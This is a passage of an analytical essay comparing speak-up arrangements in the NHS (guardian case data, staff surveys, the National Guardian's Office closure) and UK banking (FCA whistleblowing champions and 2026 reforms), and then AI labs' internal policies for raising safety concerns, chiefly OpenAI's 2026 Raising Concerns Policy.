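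Still, if all 352 callers answered the question, about 120 said that managers or colleagues had victimised them after the rules came in. Their accounts show that a champion and a written policy did not end retaliation, but they can't establish how common it was. Protect blamed a "tick-box" approach by many firms and wanted the regulators to hold senior managers to account. It heard only one side of each case, and it campaigns for stronger law.

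### Counting the cases brought to guardians

Guardians reported 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and, in successive years, 12,244, 16,199, 20,388, 20,362, 25,209, 32,167 and 38,158, the last in 2024/25. The National Guardian's Office's final report has figures for only the first half of 2025/26, when guardians received 18,113 cases, 50 fewer than in the same months of the previous year. The rapid growth had therefore stopped, at least for the moment.

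In the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2024* (2025), the last National Guardian, Jayne Chidgey-Clark, called the figures for 2024/25 "a remarkable story of growing trust", but cases had risen at about the same pace as the number of guardians since 2019/20. Clinical Services Journal's *Record numbers of HCWs speak up about safety concerns* reported nearly 600 guardians in 2019/20. There were more than 1,000 by the time of the National Guardian's Office's *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up* (2023), and NHS England (2025) counted 1,400 in May 2025. Cases per guardian were therefore about 27 in 2019/20, 25 in 2022/23 and 27 in 2024/25.

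This doesn't prove that trust stayed the same. Many of the newer guardians work in hospices, GP practices and other small organisations that produce few cases, so the average guardian in a large hospital may well have become busier. Earlier growth is even harder to interpret because, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up data*, the first two years of the series covered only NHS trusts.

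The make-up of the cases gives more to go on. A single case can fall under several headings.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | April to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 32,167 | 38,158 | 18,113 |
| Raised anonymously | 9.5% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Patient safety or quality | 18.7% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| Inappropriate attitudes and behaviours | 38.5% | 39.7% | 41.6% |
| Detriment for speaking up | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

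A case is anonymous when even the guardian doesn't know who raised it. The share of cases raised anonymously had been falling until 2022/23. A growing share may mean that more staff are afraid to give their names, but it could also mean that people who would once have said nothing are now willing to report anonymously. Between 2023/24 and 2024/25, anonymous cases rose by about 1,400 and named cases by about 4,600, so anonymous reports were not simply replacing named ones.

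The number of cases about patient safety rose from about 3,700 in 2019/20 to about 6,800 in 2024/25. Their share of all cases fell steadily from 23% over that period because complaints about behaviour and wellbeing grew faster. Staff still bring safety concerns to guardians, whose role grew out of the Mid Staffordshire scandal, but guardians now have to find those concerns among many more cases of other kinds.

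The detriment figures are the easiest to misread. Zubir Ahmed, the health minister who introduced the 2024/25 report, thought the low rate suggested progress. But as the National Guardian's Office acknowledged, not everyone who suffers detriment may report it, and someone who raised a concern anonymously may never get back in touch to say what happened. Recorded detriment could therefore fall as anonymous cases increase, even if managers behave no differently.

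The NHS rate of around 3% and the 35% of Protect's callers who suffered victimisation can't be used to compare hospitals with banks. Protect's figure covers people in enough trouble to want legal advice, while the NHS figure covers everyone who raised anything with a guardian, including people with a suggestion or a complaint about a rota, many of whom ran little risk.

Guardians also ask people whether they would speak up again. In 2024/25, 79.9% of those who gave feedback said yes, compared with 74.1% in the first half of 2025/26. The National Guardian's Office described the later figure as "sustained confidence", even though it was nearly six points lower. The office introduced a new recording system between the two periods, which may explain part of the drop.

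A bigger difficulty is that most people gave no feedback. In 2024/25 the office received 9,369 responses for 38,158 cases, or about one for every four. People said yes in 20% of all cases, gave another answer in 5%, and gave no answer in the other 75%. The true share who would say yes could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 95%. People who felt let down by the service may be less likely to answer its question.

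### What staff say in the national survey

The NHS Staff Survey reaches people who have never met a guardian. Every trust in England has to take part and invites all its eligible staff. In autumn 2025, 766,285 of the 1.5 million people invited replied, a response rate of 49%. The NHS Staff Survey (2026) has four questions on raising concerns. The percentages below are of trust staff who agreed or strongly agreed.

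| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Confident the organisation would address such a concern | 59.5 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 55.5 |
| Feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | 62.1 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 49.8 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 49.5 | 47.6 |

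All four were at a five-year low in 2025, after yearly cases had nearly doubled. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported that the 2021 figure for the question about unsafe practice was nearly five points higher than in 2017, so the 2025 result was only about a point above its level in 2017, when most guardians were new. In 2013, before the role existed, 72% of NHS staff were confident that it was safe to raise a concern, about the same share as in 2025, though the question may have been worded differently.

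In every year, more people felt safe to speak up than expected it to lead to action. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) called this the "action gap" and described the overall culture as stagnant. The office's final report called the gap "widening", but it widened only in the latest year of data. For concerns of any kind, the gap was 12.3 points in 2021 and 12.7 in 2025. For clinical concerns, it was about 15.6 points in both years. The share of people who felt safe to speak up and the share who expected action fell by similar amounts.

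The national averages hide large differences between types of trust. In community trusts, which run services such as district nursing, 69.8% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything in 2025, compared with 54.5% in ambulance trusts. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026), nearly 40% of the staff who replied across the country, over 280,000 people, could not say they felt safe.

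With so many replies, a fall of a point or two is very unlikely to be due to chance. But half the staff did not reply, and they may differ from those who did. The survey also leaves out some of the people with the least protection. Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure staffing levels wellbeing and engagement* lists employees of outside contractors among those who could not take part, and staff who work only temporary shifts have a separate survey.

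A more basic limit is that none of the four questions mentions guardians. Staff may answer according to whether their manager is good or hostile, even if they trust the guardian completely or have never heard of one. General morale probably affects the answers too. In 2025 the share of staff who would recommend their organisation as a place to work fell by nearly three points, and more people reported burnout, so confidence in speaking up was likely to fall as well.

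Falling confidence does not necessarily mean that staff are reporting less. The same survey asks staff who have experienced harassment, bullying or abuse whether they or a colleague reported it. The share who said yes rose from 48.9% in 2021 to 54.9% in 2025, the highest in five years. However, much of this abuse comes from patients and the public, and reporting a patient is far less risky than reporting a boss.

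### People who decided to say nothing

A case count can't include the people who kept quiet, and the staff survey has no question about concerns that respondents kept to themselves. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates the UK's doctors, recently put a question of this kind to doctors who had seen something wrong. Its survey covered two groups outside the usual career path. Specialty, associate specialist and specialist (SAS) doctors are mostly experienced doctors who are not consultants. Locally employed doctors work on contracts set by their own hospital, often for a year at a time.

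More than 10,500 SAS and locally employed doctors replied to the survey reported in the GMC's *Supporting careers, recognising contribution* (2026), published in October. Thirty-one per cent of SAS doctors and 23% of locally employed doctors had experienced or witnessed bullying or harassment in their role, much as in 2019. The Doctors' Association UK's *Speaking out should not put doctors' careers at risk* (2026) highlights that 67% of those who chose not to report it thought reporting would make no difference. Sixty per cent of the locally employed doctors and 54% of the SAS doctors feared consequences such as damage to their careers or their relationships with colleagues. The doctors most often named consultants, who have a good deal of influence over their prospects, as the source of the bullying or harassment.

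Slightly more of these doctors stayed quiet because they thought speaking up would change nothing than because they feared the consequences, and many evidently felt both. Similarly, in the staff survey, fewer people expect their organisation to act on a concern than feel safe raising one. An organisation that concentrates only on promising protection addresses just one of the two reasons people give for staying quiet.

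Amit Kochhar wrote in HSJ that, in the GMC's 2019 survey, two-thirds of SAS doctors who had been bullied did not report it. These doctors weren't necessarily avoiding a guardian, since some may not have known there was one. The survey also covered the whole UK, although only England has guardians under this scheme. It was about bullying, so it can't be used to estimate how many doctors stayed silent about a danger to patients.

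The main figures also miss temporary staff. The office's final review, published in March 2026, found that 60.4% of the temporary workers who took part felt they had no voice in the NHS. Many feared they would lose future shifts if they spoke up. An employer can retaliate in this way without holding a disciplinary hearing or leaving a record. AI labs that rely on contractors to test models should expect the same fear.

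Staff who are afraid to raise concerns internally sometimes take them to the regulator instead. *Staff tell Putney hospital bosses that speaking up brings repercussions* (McCarthy, 2026) covers the group that runs St George's Hospital in south London. In February 2025, Care Quality Commission inspectors examining the leadership of St George's heard from staff who feared reprisals and either raised concerns anonymously or kept quiet. Around the time of the inspection, the regulator received 23 contacts from staff who were afraid to raise patient safety concerns internally. In July 2026 the group's board gave itself only "partial assurance" that staff felt able to speak up, and that September a staff group told the directors in public that colleagues who raised concerns had faced repercussions. This doesn't show how widespread the fear was, but a board that looked only at the guardian's cases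 could have missed those 23 contacts.

### A doubling of cases at one trust

These measures are hard to read together, as an invented example shows. A trust has 5,000 staff. Its guardian receives 50 cases in the first year and 100 in the second. Two people report detriment in the first year and three in the second. Each year, about half the staff answer the survey, and 60% of those who answer say they feel safe to speak up.

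| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 100 |
| Cases per 1,000 staff | 10 | 20 |
| Reports of detriment | 2 | 3 |
| Detriment per 100 cases | 4 | 3 |
| Detriment per 1,000 staff | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Feel safe to speak up | 60% | 60% |

The chief executive could accurately tell the board that use of the service has doubled and the detriment rate has fallen by a quarter. A union representative could reply, just as accurately, that 50% more people have suffered retaliation and that staff feel no safer.

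The detriment figures are too small to settle the argument. One more report in the second year would have put the rate back at 4%. Two reports in 50 cases are statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, and three in 100 with one between about 0.6% and 9%. The rate of retaliation could have doubled or halved without the board being able to tell.

If each case arose independently, the increase in cases is too large to be due to chance, but the cases may not have been independent. If 30 people from one department came to the guardian about the same manager, the guardian may have recorded 30 cases where another guardian would have recorded one.

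Even if the cases were separate, the rise could have several causes at once. Staff may trust the guardian more, so that people who would have kept quiet now come forward. They may have more to complain about, perhaps after a merger or job cuts. They may have lost trust in their managers and be taking the guardian problems that a manager used to solve. The guardian may have gone from one day a week to three, or may have started to log every informal conversation.

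The flat survey result is weaker evidence against the happiest explanation than it looks. The 50 extra cases came from at most 50 people, or 1% of the staff. If all of them had moved from distrust to trust and nobody else had changed, the survey figure would have risen by only one point, from 60% to 61%. With about 2,500 replies, chance alone can move the result by more than that. The survey could detect a broad change in staff attitudes, but not one limited to these 50 people.

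The board could narrow down the reasons for the rise in cases by looking at where the new ones came from, since a merger would probably raise cases in the merged departments, while a better-known guardian would raise them nearly everywhere. It could also divide the number of cases by the guardian's hours. It might learn the most if the guardian asked each person what they would have done without a guardian. If 15 of the 50 in the first year and 45 of the 100 in the second said they would have told nobody, the service is reaching more people who would otherwise have stayed silent. If most of the new cases came from people who said they had already tried their manager without success, the board has a problem with its managers. People's guesses about what they would have done are unreliable, but they are directly relevant and take almost no effort to collect.

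### Why neither scheme has had a clean test

To find out whether guardians or champions had any effect, researchers would usually compare organisations that have the role with similar ones that don't. That is very hard in Britain because the roles became mandatory everywhere at once. Every large bank and insurer had to name a champion by the same day in March 2016, and every NHS trust had to have a guardian from that October, which left no comparable group of trusts without one.

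That leaves comparisons of before and after, which depend heavily on the dates chosen. The figure for the question on unsafe clinical practice rose by nearly five points in the four years to 2021, and the guardians might have been given credit. By 2025 most of that gain had gone, although the guardians were still there. The period also included a pandemic, staff shortages and strikes over pay, each of which could have affected the figures more than a part-time guardian could.

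Between the 2021 and 2025 surveys, the share of ambulance trust staff who felt safe to speak up about anything rose from 51.4% to 54.5%, while in general hospitals it fell by two points. Most of the ambulance gain came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The National Guardian's Office published a critical review of speaking up in ambulance trusts in February 2023, and an NHS England review of their culture followed. The office credited the gain to improvement work across the sector, which is plausible. But ambulance trusts started with by far the lowest score, so they had the most room to improve, and they still score lowest of the five types of trust. They also received several kinds of help at once, so nobody can separate the effect of their guardians from the rest.

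Under the banking rules, only lenders with assets of £250 million or more had to appoint a champion. A building society with £260 million is otherwise much like one with £240 million, so researchers could put the same questions to staff at firms on each side of the threshold and compare the answers. Few firms are close to the threshold, though, and some of the smaller ones may have appointed a champion anyway, which would hide part of any effect. The result would also come from small lenders and might not hold at a bank the size of Barclays.

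The NHS could still test whether full-time guardians work better than part-time ones, though it is too late to test having a guardian against having none. NHS England might pay for full-time guardians in 60 trusts that currently give the role a day a week, with 20 trusts, chosen at random, starting in each of three successive years. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, trusts still waiting would be compared with those that had started. Setting the order at random would stop keen trusts from putting themselves first. If researchers simply compared trusts that chose to invest with trusts that didn't, the results could reflect the trusts' keenness rather than the investment.

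The choice of outcome matters as much as the lottery. It would be better to ask staff whether they had a concern in the past year, whether they told anyone and what came of it, and to check independently whether people who had spoken up were still in their jobs 18 months later. The number of cases would be a poor measure, since a full-time guardian will receive more of them whatever staff think. Before it closed, the National Guardian's Office recommended that the health department research how employers implement the role. A trial like this would answer the harder question of whether the role makes a difference.

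A single company can't run a trial on that scale. A lab with several offices could still introduce a full-time speak-up post in one office first and ask staff in every office the same questions, though with so few offices only a large difference would be convincing. With the agreement of the director who oversees the service, the lab could also submit an invented concern through the normal route and record how long a reply takes, who sees the report and whether it reaches the right person. This would show whether the service works as staff have been told, but not how they feel about it.

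### Measures for a board

Boards already receive some of this information. The Guardian Service (2025), a company that supplies outside guardians, followed the national guidance in its yearly report to a hospital trust in Sussex. The guidance asks for an assessment of the cases, possible safety or staff problems, action taken to improve the culture, and recommendations. Lancashire and South Cumbria, a trust in the north-west, goes further. According to the National Guardian's Office, the trust's guardian produces a weekly dashboard for each area, which managers can compare with their own figures, and the trust draws up monthly maps of the places that cause concern.

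A board that wants to know about trust, as well as activity, could ask for six things:

- cases per 1,000 staff in each department, next to the hours the role had that year, with departments that produced no cases listed by name
- the share of cases raised anonymously, and how many people said they would otherwise have told nobody
- a yearly staff survey that asks separately whether people feel safe to speak up, whether they expect action, and whether they know and would use the person in the role
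- in the same survey, how many people had a serious concern in the past year and kept it to themselves, and why
- for a sample of closed cases, whether anyone fixed the problem and told the person who raised it, as checked by somebody who did not handle the case
- what has happened to the pay, appraisals and employment of people who spoke up, 6 and 18 months later, compared with similar colleagues.

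The board should also keep a list of serious problems it first heard about from a regulator, a journalist or a court, and ask each time whether anyone inside had known.

At a small organisation, some of these figures could reveal who spoke up. If a team of eight has one case, its manager can tell from a table broken down by team that one of the eight has complained. The person in the speak-up role can show the full breakdown to the non-executive who oversees the service and give everyone else figures for larger groups. The checks on pay and appraisals need even more care, because whoever carries them out has to know who spoke up. Someone outside human resources should do them, working from a list that no manager can see.

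## Outside bodies that support and check the role

A board that collects all these figures is still judging its own organisation. For about ten years, banks and NHS trusts both had outside bodies that could scrutinise them more rigorously. The FCA and PRA can approve or reject a bank's senior people, demand documents and impose fines. The National Guardian's Office, which closed in June 2026, could publish criticism of how the NHS treated staff who spoke up, but it could not make a trust do anything.

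### What the regulators learn about a bank's arrangements

The FCA's *SYSC 24 Senior managers and certification regime* lists the champion's role among the responsibilities that a bank or large insurer must give to a senior manager approved by the regulators, normally a non-executive. Many ordinary board members don't need approval, so the role tends to go to someone such as the chair of a board committee. The regulators approve senior managers for their posts, and the firm then chooses one of them as champion.

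FCA supervisors can ask for a firm's annual whistleblowing report to its board, as they did for their 2018 review, and firms must tell the FCA when they lose certain tribunal cases. Under *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, the FCA also considers whether a firm consulted its staff or used material from whistleblowing charities when it designed its arrangements, which gives banks a modest reason to do both.

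However, managers write the board report, and a firm can avoid the tribunal notice by settling the claim. A firm has the least control over what staff tell the FCA directly. In one case, several whistleblowers reported failings in their firm's speak-up service, and FCA supervisors feared that the failings were deterring other staff from using it. The supervisors ordered the firm to fix them, and the firm overhauled the service's governance, structure and leadership.

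### What people who reported to the FCA thought of it

That case comes from the FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023), which also describes how the regulator handles the reports it receives. The FCA received 1,041 reports between April 2021 and March 2022, containing 2,114 allegations. Its whistleblowing team records each report, explains how it will protect the person's identity and passes the case on, about 85% of the time to the supervisors responsible for the firm. The supervisors have to question the firm without revealing that anyone has reported it, so they sometimes approach the subject indirectly, which takes time. The cases they closed that year had lasted 12.25 months on average.

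By 20 April 2022, three of the year's reports had led to what the FCA calls significant action, such as enforcement or restrictions on a firm's business. Another 96 had led to smaller steps, such as a visit or a request for information, and 99 had informed the FCA's work without any direct action. The FCA was still assessing 801, and these figures do not account for the remaining 42.

In January 2022 the FCA surveyed a sample of 68 people who had recently reported to it. Twenty-one completed the survey, and three more answered some of the questions. Thirteen of the 21 had gone to the FCA because their employer had ignored an internal complaint.

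Eight of the nine people who had received a final outcome were dissatisfied with it. Seventeen had asked for progress updates, and most of them did not find the updates reassuring, with one complaint being that they "lacked substance". Twenty of the 21 thought the team had explained confidentiality at least moderately well, but nine of the 19 who rated its explanation of how their report would progress thought it was bad. Still, about half said they would report to the FCA again.

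The percentages mean little with so few replies. The FCA's own team selected the sample, and people with a grievance may have been keener to answer. Twelve of the 21 were still waiting for an outcome, which is unsurprising when cases took about a year. But respondents consistently commented that they could not tell what the FCA had done with their information, and many concluded that it had done nothing.

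The law is partly responsible, because section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the FCA to keep confidential much of what it learns from firms, including what it learns by following up a whistleblower's report. After the survey, the FCA reconsidered how much it could disclose. It promised that when it closes a case it will explain more, including its reasons for acting or not acting, and will survey every whistleblower.

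Discontent was still strong four years later. Investment Week's *FCA annual meeting dominated by whistleblower handling criticism* (2026) reports that the subject dominated the regulator's annual public meeting that October. Law360's *FCA Sets Scope Of Review Into Its Treatment Of Whistleblower* reports that a review of the FCA's dealings with a whistleblower who died by suicide will examine whether the FCA followed the required standards and its own procedures.

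The FCA requires banks to give whistleblowers feedback, yet it has left some of its own informants feeling ignored.

### Whether the 2026 reforms change the champion

The government and the regulators want to halve the burden that the Senior Managers Regime and a related scheme for less senior staff place on firms. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) set out the first phase of changes. Most took effect in April, with others following in July and September.

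This phase left the champion role in place. New guidance in April made the FCA's expectations a little clearer by describing the assignment of the role to the chief executive or various other executives as "harder to justify". In July the FCA relaxed its rules on which senior managers may hold the listed responsibilities, but not for PRA-authorised firms, which include the banks and insurers that must have a champion.

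Two of the April changes could still affect how well the regulators can follow the role. One is new guidance accepting that a large, complex firm may sometimes split a listed responsibility between two senior managers, if it can justify the split and leaves no gaps. If a bank split the champion's role, it would weaken the role's main advantage, that a single person answers for the arrangements.

The other change is to the statements that record who is responsible for what. The FCA now lets firms send the regulators updated statements every six months instead of after each change. If a bank passes the champion's job from one approved director to another, the regulators may not find out for months. Supervisors would want to ask about a quick succession of champions, but if the job changes hands twice between updates, the regulators may receive only the latest statement. The bank still has to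 keep a full record.

On 22 October 2026, the regulators opened consultations on a second phase. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) focuses on the largest proposal, which would end formal certification for staff below senior manager level and save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year. Champions are senior managers, so the change would not affect them directly.

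Another proposal might change how regulators check the role. Firms now need approval before they appoint a senior manager, but under the proposal they would only have to notify the regulators for some posts. According to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026), the number of roles that face enhanced checks would "fall significantly". HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that people appointed in this way would have the same duties as other senior managers, and that regulators could still require prior approval at particular firms. The change needs an Act of Parliament.

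The effect on champions depends on which posts move to notification. If board committee chairs do, a bank could vet its own champion, and the regulators would step in only if they had doubts afterwards. A minority of respondents to the Treasury feared that firms would appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* gave a similar warning. The risk is greater for a champion than for most senior managers, because a champion may have to challenge the people who make the appointment.

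The Treasury also plans to repeal the statutory duty to tell regulators when a firm disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules. Regulators could write a narrower version into their own rules. Many firms complained, fairly, that the present duty covers trivial breaches, but the FCA can also learn through it that a bank has disciplined a manager for retaliating against a whistleblower. Any replacement should still require firms to report those cases.

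### What the National Guardian's Office did

The NHS had no equivalent of the FCA for speaking up. The National Guardian's Office was not created by an Act of Parliament. The Care Quality Commission housed it and shared its costs with NHS England, so the office relied on funding from two of the bodies it might need to criticise.

Most of its work was practical support. NHS England's *Future of Freedom to Speak Up*, the January 2026 consultation on what should replace the office, reports that each year it trained 300 to 400 new guardians and about 1,000 existing ones took its refresher course. It also answered some 4,000 enquiries, most of them about training, guardians' contact details or data returns. Guardians contacted it 200 to 300 times a year for confidential one-to-one support, which is one contact for every five to eight of the roughly 1,500 guardians in post. That number is small,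 but the guardians who sought this support often had nobody at work with whom they could discuss a case.

The office's strongest tool was the "speak up review". When it saw a worrying pattern, it could examine one organisation or a wider theme, as it did with ambulance trusts, and publish its findings and recommendations. But it could not order a trust to reinstate anyone, discipline a manager or carry out its recommendations, so it needed publicity or help from a more powerful body to get results.

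It also published only about one review a year, for a health service with more than 200 trusts, so a board that treated its staff badly had little reason to expect one. When NHS England consulted on the closure, many respondents supported this kind of learning in principle but felt the reviews had not yet had the intended impact.

### The Dash review and the closure

In July 2025 Penny Dash published a government-commissioned review of the bodies responsible for patient safety in England. She recommended that NHS employers take over the office's responsibilities, and that NHS England run the remaining national work alongside its other efforts to listen to staff. The Care Quality Commission would check that each organisation had effective arrangements and gave its guardians the skills, training and support they needed. On this view, hospital leaders should be accountable to an inspector with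 legal powers for whether their staff can speak up. In its 10 Year Health Plan, the government agreed and concluded that the NHS no longer needed a separate office, but it kept the guardians.

The office closed on 30 June 2026, less than a year after the recommendation. The table shows where its work went. The integrated care boards in the table plan and pay for local NHS services.

| Work | Until June 2026 | From July 2026 |
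|---|---|---|
| Register of guardians | The office published a national list | Each employer publishes its own guardians' details, and the Care Quality Commission checks this at trusts |
| Training | The office ran foundation and refresher courses and monitored who had taken them | NHS England hosts the foundation course and employers make sure guardians take it; any refresher course is optional |
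| Confidential advice for guardians | The office's staff | NHS England's staff |
| Counselling for guardians | A national scheme run through the Care Quality Commission | The same scheme until 31 December 2026, then employers |
| Case data | Guardians sent figures to the office, which published them every quarter | Trusts and integrated care boards send figures to NHS England |
| Speak up reviews | About one a year | None; NHS England shares themes from its data, casework and contact with guardians |

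The case data will be harder to use. NHS England paused the national collection from GP practices and independent providers for 2026/27 while it reviews how to gather their figures. The next national total will cover fewer organisations, so it could fall for that reason alone. Employers also now submit the figures, which gives managers another opportunity to press for a guardian's cases to be played down.

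### Integration against independence

NHS England had a reasonable case for taking over much of this work. It already wrote policy on speaking up, sometimes jointly with the office, so two national bodies were producing guidance for the same guardians. A contact centre can answer most questions about training and data returns. If NHS England's analysts can compare guardians' cases with staff surveys and safety incidents, they may spot a failing hospital sooner than a small office could. Some respondents also thought guardians would benefit from NHS England's greater authority.

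The objection is strongest where guardians need someone to confide in. NHS England oversees trusts and judges their performance, and it is also a "prescribed body", meaning that the law lets workers make protected disclosures to it. If a chief executive presses a guardian for a whistleblower's name, the guardian may hesitate to ask NHS England for advice, since the call could set off an intervention before the guardian is ready. Respondents raised this fear. NHS England promised to keep its advisers "suitably separate" from the staff who deal with disclosures, but guardians will at first have to accept that promise without evidence.

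Counselling raises a similar difficulty, because respondents had little confidence that employers' own schemes would be consistent or confidential. A guardian distressed by a dispute with the trust's leaders will soon have to rely on help that those leaders arrange.

The Care Quality Commission is supposed to provide the independent check, and will look at guardians when it inspects how well a trust is led. But when NHS England set out the new system, it was still discussing with the commission how inspectors would assess compliance, so the old office was due to close before anyone had settled how the main replacement check would work. The commission's record is also mixed, as its inspections at the Countess of Chester and St George's showed.

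Ending the reviews is the hardest change to defend. The office had only partly filled the reviewing role that Francis proposed in 2015, and that role is now nobody's main job. The government could instead have answered the complaint that reviews had too little impact by making trusts respond to them. For instance, it could have required a board to publish, within three months, which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the others.

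Suzanne McCarthy, who chaired the board that oversaw the National Guardian's Office, wrote in the office's final annual report (2026) that its closure "is not the end of speaking up". The guardians do remain in post, but after five months it is impossible to tell whether they have become less willing to challenge their employers. The current arrangements may not last long, because the government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department.

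On balance, moving the training and routine enquiries was sensible. Confidential advice and published reviews depend much more on independence, and the government could have kept a small body just for those.

### Choosing an outside check for a new scheme

An organisation that creates a speak-up role can rely on a regulator that can impose sanctions, join or set up a support office without that power, hire an outside adviser, or have no outside check. These four main options differ most when a concern is urgent. Suppose a researcher at an AI lab reports that managers cut short a safety test on a model they plan to release in three weeks, and the person in the speak-up role can't get an answer from the managers.

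A regulator with the right powers could demand the test records and penalise the lab for hiding them, and that prospect may make the managers answer. But if the regulator worked at the speed of the FCA's supervisors in 2021/22, the model would have been in use for about a year before the case closed. A regulator for AI would need a fast route for concerns about an imminent release, and staff who could judge whether the test mattered. A company can't create such a regulator itself, but it can make sure that staff know about any that exists and that no contract discourages them from contacting it.

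A support office could not demand the records, but it could tell the person in the speak-up role, within a day, how others had dealt with managers who did not respond and which non-executive to approach. It could also train people for the role and compare figures from different companies, which no single lab can do. Several labs could fund an office together. The history of the National Guardian's Office suggests that they should commit the money for several years, so that no member can cut its funding after a critical report. They should also give the office the right to publish its findings and agree to respond publicly.

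Hiring an adviser is the quickest option, since a lab could have a law firm or specialist company in place within weeks. The adviser could ring the non-executives about the researcher's concern the same afternoon. But the lab can end the contract, a weakness shared by external guardians in the NHS. The non-executives should therefore choose the adviser and sign a fixed-term contract, and the adviser should be free to tell staff if the lab ends it early. An adviser who handles cases should not also audit how well the lab handles them.

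An outside check costs money and means sharing secrets with outsiders, which is a real concern for a lab. But some banks were late with their first annual report when the FCA reviewed them in 2018, and they might have gone years without one if nobody outside had asked to see it.

A single lab would do best to start with an adviser who has a protected contract, and a clear right for staff to go to any regulator. The adviser should look at original case records at least once a year, because a summary written by managers would leave the adviser as poorly informed as a part-time champion. A shared support office is worth adding once several labs have people in the role, since its main benefits come from bringing those people together.

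## What AI labs offer staff who want to raise a safety concern

In late 2026, someone at OpenAI or Anthropic who is worried about a model can use an anonymous reporting line or go to a compliance team or a senior officer. Neither company has published details of a role like that of the NHS guardian, whose job is to hear staff in person. Neither names a director responsible for the whole reporting system, as a bank must. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less, so outsiders must rely on codes of conduct and some of the companies' answers to a survey.

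### OpenAI: safety concerns and misconduct

The current version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), issued on 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct, which mostly means breaking the law or company policy, from "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as any good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include dangerous new capabilities, weak protection against known misuse, gaps in testing or launch processes, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on severe risks.

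This definition is about as wide as the FCA's "reportable concern". A researcher who thinks a safety test was too easy could raise that without showing that anyone had broken a rule. But OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to take it | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary working discussions, or Compliance or the Integrity Line |
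| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No time given |
| What follows | An investigation of the facts | A review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation |
| News of progress | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Compliance reports when the review has ended |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some types of case | None specified |
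| Telling the board | The Audit Committee may hear, depending on seriousness | The Safety and Security Committee may hear, "as appropriate" |

The Compliance team manages the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports. When a safety concern arrives, Compliance consults people who know the subject and checks whether the right decision-makers are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. If so, it can treat the matter as a business or policy decision without escalating it. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

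OpenAI's reason is that experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe. A compliance officer is indeed poorly placed to overrule them. The review should work well when a warning has not reached the people who need it. It helps much less when those people have heard the warning and dismissed it, as the executives at the Countess of Chester did, because the right people have already made an informed decision.

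Some concerns fit both categories. For example, a researcher might report that managers cut short a safety test that the Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI lists failure to follow the framework as a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct. Whether the researcher gets an investigation and an update within 30 days may therefore depend on whether the managers acted intentionally, which the researcher probably doesn't know. The policy has no procedure for challenging how a concern is classified.

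### What OpenAI changed from the 2024 version

OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line in April 2024 and first published its policy that October, after a public row over restrictive agreements with departing staff. The three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024) mentioned AI safety only in connection with breaches of laws, regulations or company policies. It directed objections to a product launch to the teams responsible for that subject, so a researcher's complaint could end up with the people who had made the decision. OpenAI could choose whether to give feedback to the person who raised a concern.

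The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI workers and campaigns for labs to publish their policies, had assessed the 2024 version and sent its findings to OpenAI. The company replied that it was already revising the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns, the deadlines and the larger role for Compliance. Under the old policy, the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, had been heavily involved.

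AIWI is a little generous in crediting OpenAI for the deadlines, since OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct. AIWI also listed many remaining gaps, including that OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives, offers no appeal, and describes no monitoring of whether the system works. It warned that promises in a company policy may not be legally enforceable. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and based it on the document, so OpenAI may do some of what AIWI found missing without having written it down.

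OpenAI's new text is weaker than the old one. In 2024 the company told staff that it had a process for taking certain categories of misconduct directly to the board's Audit Committee. Now it says only that it "may" notify the committee.

The other loss is a ban on trying to identify people who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2024 policy applied this ban to everyone at OpenAI, but the main text of the public 2026 policy does not include it. OpenAI instead assures staff that it cannot access the technical data that would identify them, and that it can exchange messages with them through the line. That protects people from being traced through the reporting tool, but a security team could still search document histories or work out who had attended a meeting. OpenAI may have kept the ban in an internal rule, and a search meant to intimidate someone could count as retaliation under the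 2026 policy.

OpenAI's policy has no separate procedure for a concern about the chief executive. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but after establishing the facts, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree the outcome. The policy does not specify who that would be if the chief executive were the subject.

### Anthropic: one published channel for one set of commitments

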